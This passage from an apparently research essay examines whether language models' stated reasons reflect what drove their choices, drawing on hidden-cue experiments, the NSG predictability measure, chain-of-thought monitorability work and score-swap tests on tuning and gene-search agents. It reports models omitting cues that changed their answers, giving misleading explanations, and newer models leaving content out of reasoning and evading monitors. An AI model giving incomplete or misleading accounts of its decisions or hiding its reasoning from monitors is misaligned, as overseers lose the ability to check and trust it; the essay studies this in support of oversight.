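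One objection is that R1 could solve the puzzles without the true note, and an explanation doesn't have to list everything that made no difference. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to choose to ignore the note, and that a faithful account would include that choice. This seems too demanding, since no explanation could meet that standard. Their better evidence is that R1 was less likely to double-check its work when the true note was in the prompt, so the note did affect something. They add that they could observe only what R1 wrote about rechecking, which may differ from what it computed.

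*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested which written steps affect the answer and found that adding a cue sharply reduced the number of such steps, even when the model would have given the same answer without the cue. A cue can thus replace part of the reasoning without changing the conclusion. In the invented tuning case, a learning rate of 0.001 is both a common default and a sensible next step after 0.003. If the model chose 0.001 partly because it is a default, the puzzle results suggest that the model would be unlikely to mention this in its rationale, because the trials support the same value.

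### Contradictions without a planted cue

All these experiments add something artificial to the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?" One answer in each pair must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times, giving its reasoning each time.

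Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, giving as its reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no again, this time with the explanation that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. Either explanation might convince someone who saw only that one. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

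Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or towards no, and its mistakes went in the same direction. The share of pairs that met all three conditions was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

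The wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and this could account for many of the unfaithful pairs. The model might recall one release date when a film comes first in the sentence and another when it comes second, then give its real reasoning from a wrong date. For the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts and no change of argument. In another 18%, the model used the same facts both times but switched its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the lean towards yes or no was partly detectable inside the network before the model began to reason.

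The test catches only large contradictions, so the low rates don't show that the remaining explanations were faithful. A model that answered both questions correctly using reasoning it never mentioned would pass. Still, most of the newer models in the study rarely contradicted themselves in this way, which counts against the strongest sceptical claim, that written reasoning is mostly unrelated to how a model reaches its answer.

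### How far the results reach

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were too easy to require written reasoning. A model can notice and follow a hint without writing anything down, so its reasoning text need not mention the hint. When a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to write down some of its working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which treats the reasoning trace as a scratchpad rather than a narrative.

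Whether this reply applies to a tuner depends on how hard the choice is. Reading three rows of a table and writing 0.001 is easy, and over ten trials GPT-4 Turbo did no better when Zhang and colleagues asked it for a written analysis first. Written reasoning could help more when the model has to weigh thirty trials of a dozen interacting settings. Even then, the reply gives more reason to trust the trace than the rationale, which the model may write after it has finished the difficult reasoning.

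Others argue that the model may have left out the professor's opinion because it didn't seem worth mentioning to the person who had put it in the prompt. That may well explain some omissions, and it would make them less sinister. But the stored rationale would still be incomplete for an engineer who reads it months later without the prompt.

The most serious difficulty for the sceptics is how much the rates vary, even for a single model. Five studies tested versions of DeepSeek-R1:

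| Study | Task and cue | Cases counted | Mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Exam questions, hints to wrong answers | All | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Exam questions, six kinds of hint | Influenced by the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Exam questions, a professor's opinion | Switched to the hint | 59% |
| Young | Exam questions, five kinds of more explicit hint | Switched to the hint | 74.8% |
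| Cornish and Rogers | Logic puzzles, a developer's note | Switched to the hint | 97% |

Young attributes the gap with Chen and colleagues' results to the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Whatever the mix of causes, the rates in this table can't be applied to a tuner. But the studies do show that a fluent, sensible explanation can omit what changed the decision, and that this happens often enough to need checking.

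### A hidden cue for a tuner

In tuning, the nearest equivalent of the professor's opinion is a default value. Suppose the engineer with the image classifier runs the fourth turn 50 times with the usual prompt, then 50 times with an added line that gives the default learning rate as 0.0017. The model is unlikely to choose such an unusual value without that line. The engineer repeats each version because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

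Suppose the model proposes a learning rate of 0.0017 once without the line about the default and 26 times with it. The line is then responsible for about 25 of the proposals. If only 5 of the 26 rationales mention the default, about 20 omit what led the model to that number. The model might instead write that 0.003 beat 0.01, so a lower rate should help, which is true and consistent with 0.0017.

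List order is a cleaner cue, because position is never a good reason to prefer a setting. BORA's language model sometimes picks two of five candidates, so a test could shuffle the five and ask again to see whether its picks change. The effect may be small. When Young moved the target answer to the top of the list, only 186 answers switched in nearly 6,000 runs, far fewer than with any written cue.

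Labels may influence both a model's choice and the reasons it gives. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program. They kept the summaries fixed but swapped the labels or added a meaningless official-looking badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted with the labels. The shift was smaller when the judge had to write notes quoting the document and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The same test for a tuner would leave every configuration and score in the history unchanged and move a label such as "recommended" from one row to another.

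An unfaithful reason would be harder to spot in tuning than in a quiz. A model that follows a false hint in a quiz has to defend a wrong answer, and a careful reader may find the flaw. When a model tunes a setting, several values are usually defensible, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect where more than one argument is valid. All 26 rationales for 0.0017 could be sound, and the engineer would see the effect of the default only by comparing the two sets of runs.

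## The case that an incomplete explanation can still be useful

Some researchers take the middle view that a model's explanation can omit part of what produced a decision and still be useful, as long as it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour or check it. They ask what a reader can do with the stated reason, while people who defend required explanations and people who distrust them both ask whether it is the real one. Someone who says "I took the train because of the snow" leaves out almost everything that went on in their brain, but a friend who hears it can predict that they will drive when the roads are clear.

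This standard is easier to meet than full faithfulness, but an explanation can still fail it. If the speaker also takes the train in July, the remark about snow has misled the friend.

### Predicting the next answer

Hidden-cue tests give a result only when the cue changes an answer, which happens less often as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, wanted a test that would keep working on the best models. It has four steps, shown here with heart disease, one of their seven subjects:

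1. A model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same medical dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first model's answer about the first one. It predicts what the first model will say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
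4. The first model answers for the second patient, and the researchers score both predictions.

The second patient is a real case from the data. Some earlier tests inserted random words or let a language model rewrite the question, which could produce patients who make no medical sense.

An explanation has less room to help when the predictor is already good without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible, and call the result the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

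$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30%. A value of 100% means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five different predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family had more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

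How much the explanations helped depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, the NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For some combinations of model and subject, the explanations didn't help at all.

Randomness accounts for some of the shortfall, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by asking two models the same questions many times. For Qwen3-32B, an ideal predictor would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. The NSG from the model's own explanations was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

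### Explanations from an outsider

These gains could arise without any self-knowledge. The explanation "chest pain and a flat ST segment suggest heart disease" gives a predictor information about heart disease that a textbook would also provide. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for both kinds of explanation, averaged over the top three models in each family.

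| Family explained | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better in every model family, and the differences are too consistent to be luck. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the advantage may come from a model seeing its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma models don't write one and still showed a small advantage.

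The table also shows that an outsider's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit, although the outsider could not have known anything about the computation behind the answer. Most of the predictive value therefore comes from general knowledge of the subject, so an explanation can be predictive without being faithful. A tuner's developer could make the same comparison by asking a different model to justify each proposal. If those justifications predict the tuner's later choices equally well, the tuner's own rationales contain nothing that an informed outsider could not have written.

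### Explanations that mislead everyone

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. They report these rates for a smaller and a larger model in each family:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
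| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

In one of GPT-5.2's failures, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue straight again after the men and women changed places, but it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

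Most of the failures looked different from that example, which suggests a model hiding a bias. In the income task, explanations misled predictors no more often when the two people differed in sex or race than when they didn't. In the breast cancer task, a misleading explanation was 1.83 times as likely when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. A difference in the degree of malignancy, which affected the models' answers most, didn't raise the risk. So the models seem to have had trouble explaining how certain features affected their answers. A tuner could have the same problem, giving reasons that predict its changes to the learning rate well but its changes to dropout badly.

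Explanations that help on average can still mislead someone who relies on a single one. If a tuner's rationales misled readers as often as the larger models' explanations did here, about two of the rationales in a 30-trial search would mislead every reader, and nothing in the text would identify them.

### What the rationale should let a reader predict

In the invented tuning case, the model returned to a dropout of 0.1 and lowered the learning rate to 0.001, because "the lower learning rate gained 3 points, and more dropout lost 0.8." Suppose trial 3, with dropout of 0.3, had scored 84.8% instead of 83.2%. A reader who trusts the rationale should predict that the model would still lower the learning rate but would keep dropout at 0.3 or raise it.

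That prediction is so easy that it hardly tests the rationale. Trial 3 would now be the best row in the table, and most readers would expect the model to build on it without having seen any explanation. The NSG takes this into account by giving no credit for predictions the reader would have got right anyway. Other changes to the history are more revealing:

| Change to the history | Prediction from the rationale | Does the rationale add much? |
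|---|---|---|
| Trial 3 scores 84.8% | Dropout stays at 0.3 or rises | No, since trial 3 is now the best |
| Trial 2 scores 79.0% | Higher learning rate, more dropout | A little, since trial 2 now loses to both other trials |
| Trial 3 scores 83.9% | Unclear | No, since the rationale doesn't say how small a loss would still count |

The last row shows how to improve the rationale. The model could have written that it would keep the higher dropout unless it lowered the score by at least half a point, because smaller differences may be noise. A reader could then predict that the model would keep dropout at 0.3 after a score of 83.9%, which is only 0.1 points lower. If the model returned to a dropout of 0.1 anyway, the stated threshold would have misled the reader.

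To compute an NSG, the developer would need to turn such cases into yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the next configuration use dropout of 0.2 or more?" If a predictor answers 15 of 20 such questions correctly without the rationale and 17 with it, the NSG is 40%. Mayne and colleagues tested only choices between two answers and regard free text as an open problem. Their test also assumes that the related case is close to the original. If the developer replaced the image classifier with a speech recogniser, the predictor would need information about how the model approaches speech, which the rationale did not include.

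Whether a model writes its reason before or after it answers may matter a great deal. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small open-weight models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested whether the models' explanations helped GPT-5-mini predict their answers to another question on the same passage. Short justifications written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points.

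Part of that difference probably arises because the reasoning contains the answer to the next question. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question was when that office was founded. One model's reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers, though less well. Mayne and colleagues randomized the order of answer and explanation and reached the same overall conclusion with reasoning traces as with the explanations that users see. Still, a tuner that writes a one-line reason after the values uses the format that did badly in Hong and Roth's comparison.

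### Explanations to act on

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose another measure of usefulness, which is whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They think models' explanations of their own answers are often highly plausible and may not be faithful, but can still be highly actionable. They recommend reading an explanation as an argument to evaluate, which may reveal assumptions and alternatives the reader had missed.

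They also insist that actionability complements faithfulness but can't replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These two positions are in tension, because if an explanation's value lies in its argument, it shouldn't matter whether the argument describes how the model decided.

In tuning, whether an incomplete explanation is useful depends on what the engineer needs to do. An engineer deciding whether the fourth trial is worth a night of computing can check the rationale against the table and judge whether a lower learning rate makes sense, regardless of how the model arrived at the proposal. To repair the tuner, though, the engineer needs to know how the model chose. If the rationale cites the trials when the model was copying a default from the prompt, the engineer may spend a week improving how the prompt presents the trials and leave the default in place.

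Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that experiments can settle which explanations are faithful. A language model may change its answer because of spacing or punctuation, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model used the altered fact. They also argue that a model has no access to the process behind its outputs. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations is evidence against the absolute form of that claim. The punctuation problem is easier to address, because a developer can rerun the turn with a harmless change of wording and see how much the proposals vary.

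### Reasoning that the model has to write down

The arguments so far would apply to any explanation, but there is also a reason to expect the reasoning trace in particular to contain some of the real computation. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes the next token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. The model can add 36 and 59 without writing any intermediate results, but for a long enough calculation it has to put some of the work into text, which an observer can read.

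According to the necessity argument, the model does some of its reasoning in the text it writes. It may still have picked its approach for a reason it never wrote down. The text also has to stay in ordinary language for an observer to follow it, since the model could do the same reasoning in a private code.

The best-known statement of the middle view is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. They point out that some AI systems think in human language, which gives observers an opportunity to search that text for signs of an intent to misbehave. They acknowledge that this method will miss some misbehaviour, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions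 affect it.

They want to protect monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well observers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The trace is one source of that evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that reading the trace can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

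*Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind that work, scores an observer by multiplying the share of problem cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Suppose an observer reads the records of tuning proposals, some of which came from a default. If it flags 60% of those and clears 90% of the others, it scores 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. An observer that flags everything scores zero. A tuner's records can therefore be worth reading even if many of its rationales leave out the default, as long as something else in the trace or the pattern of choices reveals it.

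### Is a learning rate hard enough to choose?

The necessity argument helps only if the task is too long for the network to do internally, and choosing a learning rate from three trials is almost certainly short enough. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo did better without a written analysis even over thirty trials.

Current models can do far more without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes AISI's tests of how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Tuning is a different task from mathematics, but few engineers would need 40 minutes to choose the fourth trial in the invented case.

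Tuning is also hard in a different way from mathematics. A long proof is hard because it has many steps, which more reasoning can complete. The best learning rate for a new network is hard to find mostly because nobody knows how that network will respond, and only another trial can show this. A model with little information may guess quickly, and a reader could not judge how hard the decision was from the length of the text around the guess.

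Some parts of the work might still require written steps, such as editing training code or estimating from repeated runs how much of a difference is noise. A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't need to, because its training has made this a habit. For most tuning decisions, the case for reading the trace depends on that habit, which can change from one model to the next.

### How long the conditions will last

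OpenAI tracks two abilities that could make a model's trace less informative. The first is how much the model can do without written reasoning, which bears directly on the necessity argument. The second, controllability, is how well the model can change its written reasoning when told to, for example by leaving out certain words.

At first, the evidence on whether models can control their reasoning was reassuring. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, researchers gave 13 models problems together with an instruction about their reasoning. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer or received more reinforcement learning. In one small model trained on mathematics, it fell more than tenfold.

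Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. It also found that models that predict text better after pretraining, the first stage of training, can do more without written reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

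The architectural result follows from the necessity argument, which assumes that the network can take only so many steps before it writes a token. A looped design, which runs the text through the same layers several times, allows more steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, says that GPT-6 Astra reportedly has such a design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that could help developers anticipate some of this, because they can calculate it from the architecture and training plan before training starts. The measure is meant to complement direct tests of monitorability.

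AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. When explicitly instructed, newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. It also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at evading a monitor in a simulated test.

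Much of this research concerns models that might deliberately hide information, but there is no obvious reason for a tuner to conceal that it used a default. For tuning, the more important trend is probably that models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning, so a model can make the choice before it starts writing. A test of one model's explanations is therefore weak evidence about its successor's, and a developer who switches to a newer model would need to check the rationales again.

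A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning even if it doesn't reflect what the model is computing. For that reason, OpenAI has committed to not training directly on the reasoning traces of its frontier models. It later discovered that it had accidentally done so in some training runs, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely convincing.

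Even if a developer avoids training on the model's reasoning trace, a tuner's rationale is normally part of the answer, which developers do train on. That training has already pushed the text that most tuning systems store as the explanation toward what pleases its readers.

### Training for more informative reasoning

The trend may be partly reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that ordinary training shapes a trace to help the model reach a good answer, which does not guarantee that the trace contains what an observer needs for a different purpose. They therefore add a training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows it.

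For each prompt, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives output $i$ after trace $k$, and $L_i$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens. The fraction inside the logarithm compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces for the same prompt.

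Suppose a tuner writes four traces for the fourth turn, and the first leads it to propose a learning rate of 0.001. The probability of that proposal is 0.8 after the first trace and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.4, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If the probability were 0.8 after all four traces, the logarithm would be zero and the trace would receive no credit, because the model was equally likely to propose 0.001 whichever trace it wrote.

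Two further features of the training limit unwanted side effects. It concentrates on the least informative traces, so a model can't score well by improving traces that were already good. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages private codes in which an innocent phrase stands for a particular answer.

Anwar and colleagues first used the method on a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to write shorter reasoning. That earlier training had made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow, as judged by another model. On a set of difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. The method also made reasoning more informative in two models that had learned to conceal misbehaviour.

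The method also helped undamaged models. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and asked other models to predict from part of its reasoning whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. On one benchmark, a predictor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%. On the science questions, the share of traces containing at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer rose from 42% to 45%, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference, and the traces became longer.

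A trace can become more informative because the model reveals more about the same decision, or because it makes different decisions. Anwar and colleagues call these revelation and replacement, and saw signs of both. With replacement, a tuner that used to pick 0.001 by default might start to pick values that its reasoning supports. Its explanations would then be more accurate, but it would also tune better or worse than before.

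A trace containing only "use a learning rate of 0.001" could score highly under this reward because it makes the output nearly certain, but it explains nothing. The formula compares different traces for the same prompt and doesn't check whether the text would help a reader predict the model's choice after a different set of trial results. Mayne and colleagues suggest using the NSG itself as a training reward, which would address this more directly. For a tuner, that would mean changing scores in the history during training, rerunning the turn, and rewarding the original rationale if it let a predictor foresee the new choice.

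## Does the choice depend on the results that the explanation cites?

A developer can also test a tuner already in use by changing the scores in its history. Tuning rationales usually cite earlier trials, as in "the lower learning rate gained 3 points, and more dropout lost 0.8." If the model would have proposed the same values whatever those scores were, the rationale is wrong about what caused the choice.

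### Swapping two scores

In the invented case, the developer can exchange the scores of trials 1 and 2 and leave the rest of the prompt alone:

| Trial | Learning rate | Dropout | True accuracy | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 83.2% | 83.2% |

After the swap, the results contradict both claims in the rationale. Lowering the learning rate now appears to have lost 3 points, and raising dropout appears to have gained 2.2. If the model chose for the stated reasons, it should now keep the learning rate at 0.01 or raise it, and be more likely to raise dropout.

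As with the hidden default, the developer runs the turn 50 times with each version of the table and compares the proposals. Suppose that with the true scores, 40 runs propose a learning rate of 0.001 and 10 propose 0.002. The swapped scores could then have several effects:

| Proposals after the swap | What they would show |
|---|---|
| 0.001 in 40 runs, 0.002 in 10 | The two scores had no visible effect on the learning rate, so the rationale gives the wrong cause. |
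| 0.02 in 40 runs, 0.001 in 10 | The scores mattered, and in the direction that the rationale implies. |
| 0.005 in 40 runs, 0.001 in 10 | The scores mattered, but not in the way the rationale implies. The model may take the best trial and lower its learning rate out of habit. |
| 0.02 in 25 runs, 0.001 in 25 | The scores mattered, but a default or a habit often outweighed them. |

Two sets of runs will differ a little even if the swap has no effect. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, correct for this by subtracting the average disagreement within each set from the disagreement between the sets:

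$$T = d_{\text{between}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{true}} + d_{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{between}}$ is the probability that a run with the true scores and a run with the swapped scores give different proposals. Each of the other two terms is the probability that two runs with the same scores give different proposals. If the swap moves 40 proposals to 0.02 and leaves 10 at 0.001, then $d_{\text{between}}$ is 0.84, each of the other terms is 0.32, and $T$ is 0.52. If the swap has no effect, $T$ is zero on average.

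When the proposals don't change, the main alternative explanation is that the model relied on prior knowledge, meaning what it learned before it saw any trial. This isn't necessarily a mistake. An experienced engineer who saw 0.01 beat 0.003 once might attribute that to luck and try 0.001 anyway, but couldn't honestly cite the earlier scores as the reason.

### Shuffled results in a search for genes

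Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran a test of this kind on a search for genes that change a cell's behaviour when researchers switch them off, such as how much of an immune-signalling protein the cell makes. The search covers over 18,000 genes. In each of five rounds, a language model picks 128 genes and then sees their measured effects, which a program looks up in existing data. A gene with a large enough effect is a hit.

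They used the agent from *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) without its external tools. That paper presents the agent's explanations as one of its strengths. For instance, it describes how a second model, which criticises the agent's picks, gives clear reasons for choosing particular genes. The agent's own reply includes a reflection, a research plan and the list of genes.

For the control, Gupta and colleagues gave each gene the result of some other gene. The table shows how many hits Claude 3.5 Sonnet found with each kind of feedback, averaged over five runs:

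| Dataset | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 |

They ran the same comparison with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. In nine of the 15 comparisons, the agent found more hits with the shuffled results than with the true ones.

In the IL2 data, Claude found more than twice as many hits as a random choice of 640 genes, which would find about 23 of the 654. The true results were also useful for choosing genes. Gupta and colleagues gave them to two classical methods, along with the language model's own numerical representations of the genes, and on most datasets at least one of these methods beat the agent built on the same model. On IL2, a Gaussian process found 148 hits and the Llama agent found 39. They conclude that the agent's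 picks come mainly from prior knowledge. If so, the agent's reflections on the previous round's hits would describe results that had little effect on its next list.

However, the experiment counted hits and did not check whether the agent's picks changed. An agent could drop one family of genes after a bad round, choose another that is no better, and finish with the same number of hits. The experiment therefore shows that the results didn't help the search, but it is only indirect evidence that the agent ignored them.

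### Newer models gain something from the results

A larger study, *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), found that seeing earlier results does help. It tested language models on 20 searches that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. In the control, the prompt still listed the genes that the model had already tried but no longer showed which were hits. Every model tested this way did worse without the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 4.71 times as many hits as random selection to 4.38 times, and GLM-5.1 fell from 4.00 to 3.65.

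Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, also set out to challenge the earlier finding. They ran 800 replicated experiments with Cell Painting, a method that stains and photographs cells to show how a change affected them. They compared an agent that revised its hypotheses after each round with a baseline that used only what the model had learned in training. Edwards and colleagues summarise the results as showing that sufficiently capable models can benefit substantially from the feedback.

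The difference in models is a likelier explanation for the disagreement than the type of control. Gupta and colleagues' shuffling test used models from 2024, while Edwards and colleagues later used much stronger ones. The later searches also ran for twice as many rounds, which gave the models more to learn from. The type of control probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Gupta and colleagues gave the agent false results and Edwards and colleagues gave it none. False results should do more damage to a model that relies on them, which makes it more surprising that Gupta and colleagues found no loss.

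The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Gemini lost 7% of its score without results. For Claude, a 7% loss would have been about four of its 59 hits on IL2, and its totals in the earlier study differed by up to six hits in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues could easily have missed such a small effect.

The experiment by Edwards and colleagues may understate how much the models can learn from results. The researchers told the model to use only its knowledge of biology and to return just a list of genes. They also chose searches in which a language model could already predict some of the hits from the description alone, which favours prior knowledge.

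Even so, the models left much of the information in the results unused. Edwards and colleagues trained a small network on 1,349 earlier searches to choose genes based on the results so far. When Gemini chose for three rounds and then this network took over, the score rose from 4.71 to 5.67.

If a model keeps over 90% of its score without seeing any results, most of its success must come from what it already knew. If it said it chose every gene on a list because of the previous round's hits, it would probably be exaggerating the hits' role, though it could be right about a few of the genes.

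### Swapped scores in a tuning task

Xu and colleagues measured the choices themselves, on a task much closer to tuning. They gave GPT-6 Astra eight finished trials from a menu of 96 configurations, each combining options such as classifier type and regularisation strength. The model ran three new experiments, seeing each result before it chose the next, and then submitted one configuration. They repeated this over 48 tasks with four versions of the starting history. The "change" columns give $T$, measured against the runs with the true history.

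| Starting history | Change in first experiment | Change in submission | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | – | – | 0.618 |
| Scores swapped between configurations | 0.708 | 0.875 | 0.359 |
| Rows moved, each with its own score | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.617 |
| Configurations renamed throughout | −0.042 | −0.021 | 0.619 |

Moving the rows serves as a control because it rearranges the prompt but leaves every configuration with its own score. This change had almost no effect, so the model was responding to which configuration had earned which score. The false scores influenced it so strongly that three new experiments didn't correct its choices. Random search, given the same false history, did better (0.443). If GPT-6 Astra had written in these runs that it chose a configuration because of the earlier scores, that explanation would have easily passed the swap test.

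Yet with the true scores, the model barely beat random search, which scored 0.610. A model's choices can depend heavily on the results without improving the search much, which is another reason not to infer what information a model used from how well it performed.

Prior knowledge may account for much of the contrast with the gene searches. A model may know decades of published research about a named gene, but a sampling policy's name doesn't show whether it will suit a new dataset. In a simpler experiment with four sampling strategies, Xu and colleagues used readable names in some runs and meaningless labels in others. Swapping the scores changed the choices equally often in both, and GPT-6 Astra always chose the strategy with the highest average score in its history. Because the histories were built so that simple rules would lead to different choices, real logs may give less clear-cut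 results.

Reordering the rows also changed 15% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's choices, compared with under 2% for three versions of GPT-5.6, though differences between the tests make the figures hard to compare. A rationale is unlikely to mention that a trial mattered because of its position in the list.

New evidence can undo the effect of a false history. In a debugging task, swapping the recorded test results changed the agent's first patch in 60% of comparisons but its final patch in only 17%. An explanation that cites those results may therefore be much more accurate for the first patch than for the final one.

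### One report or six

A tuner might use the first results it sees and ignore the later ones. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested the value of repeated feedback on 36 sets of measurements of mutated proteins. Anthropic's language model Opus 5 adjusted the settings of a small statistical model that predicts how well each mutant works. The search started with 96 measurements and added 96 more in each of six rounds.

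In one version, the language model read a new diagnostic report every round and revised its advice. In another, it gave a single recommendation in the first round, and the program kept retraining with those settings. The repeated reports did not detectably improve how well the final predictor ranked unseen mutants. The difference was −0.011 on the study's scale (95% interval −0.028 to +0.007). Replacing the detailed report with a single score also made almost no difference.

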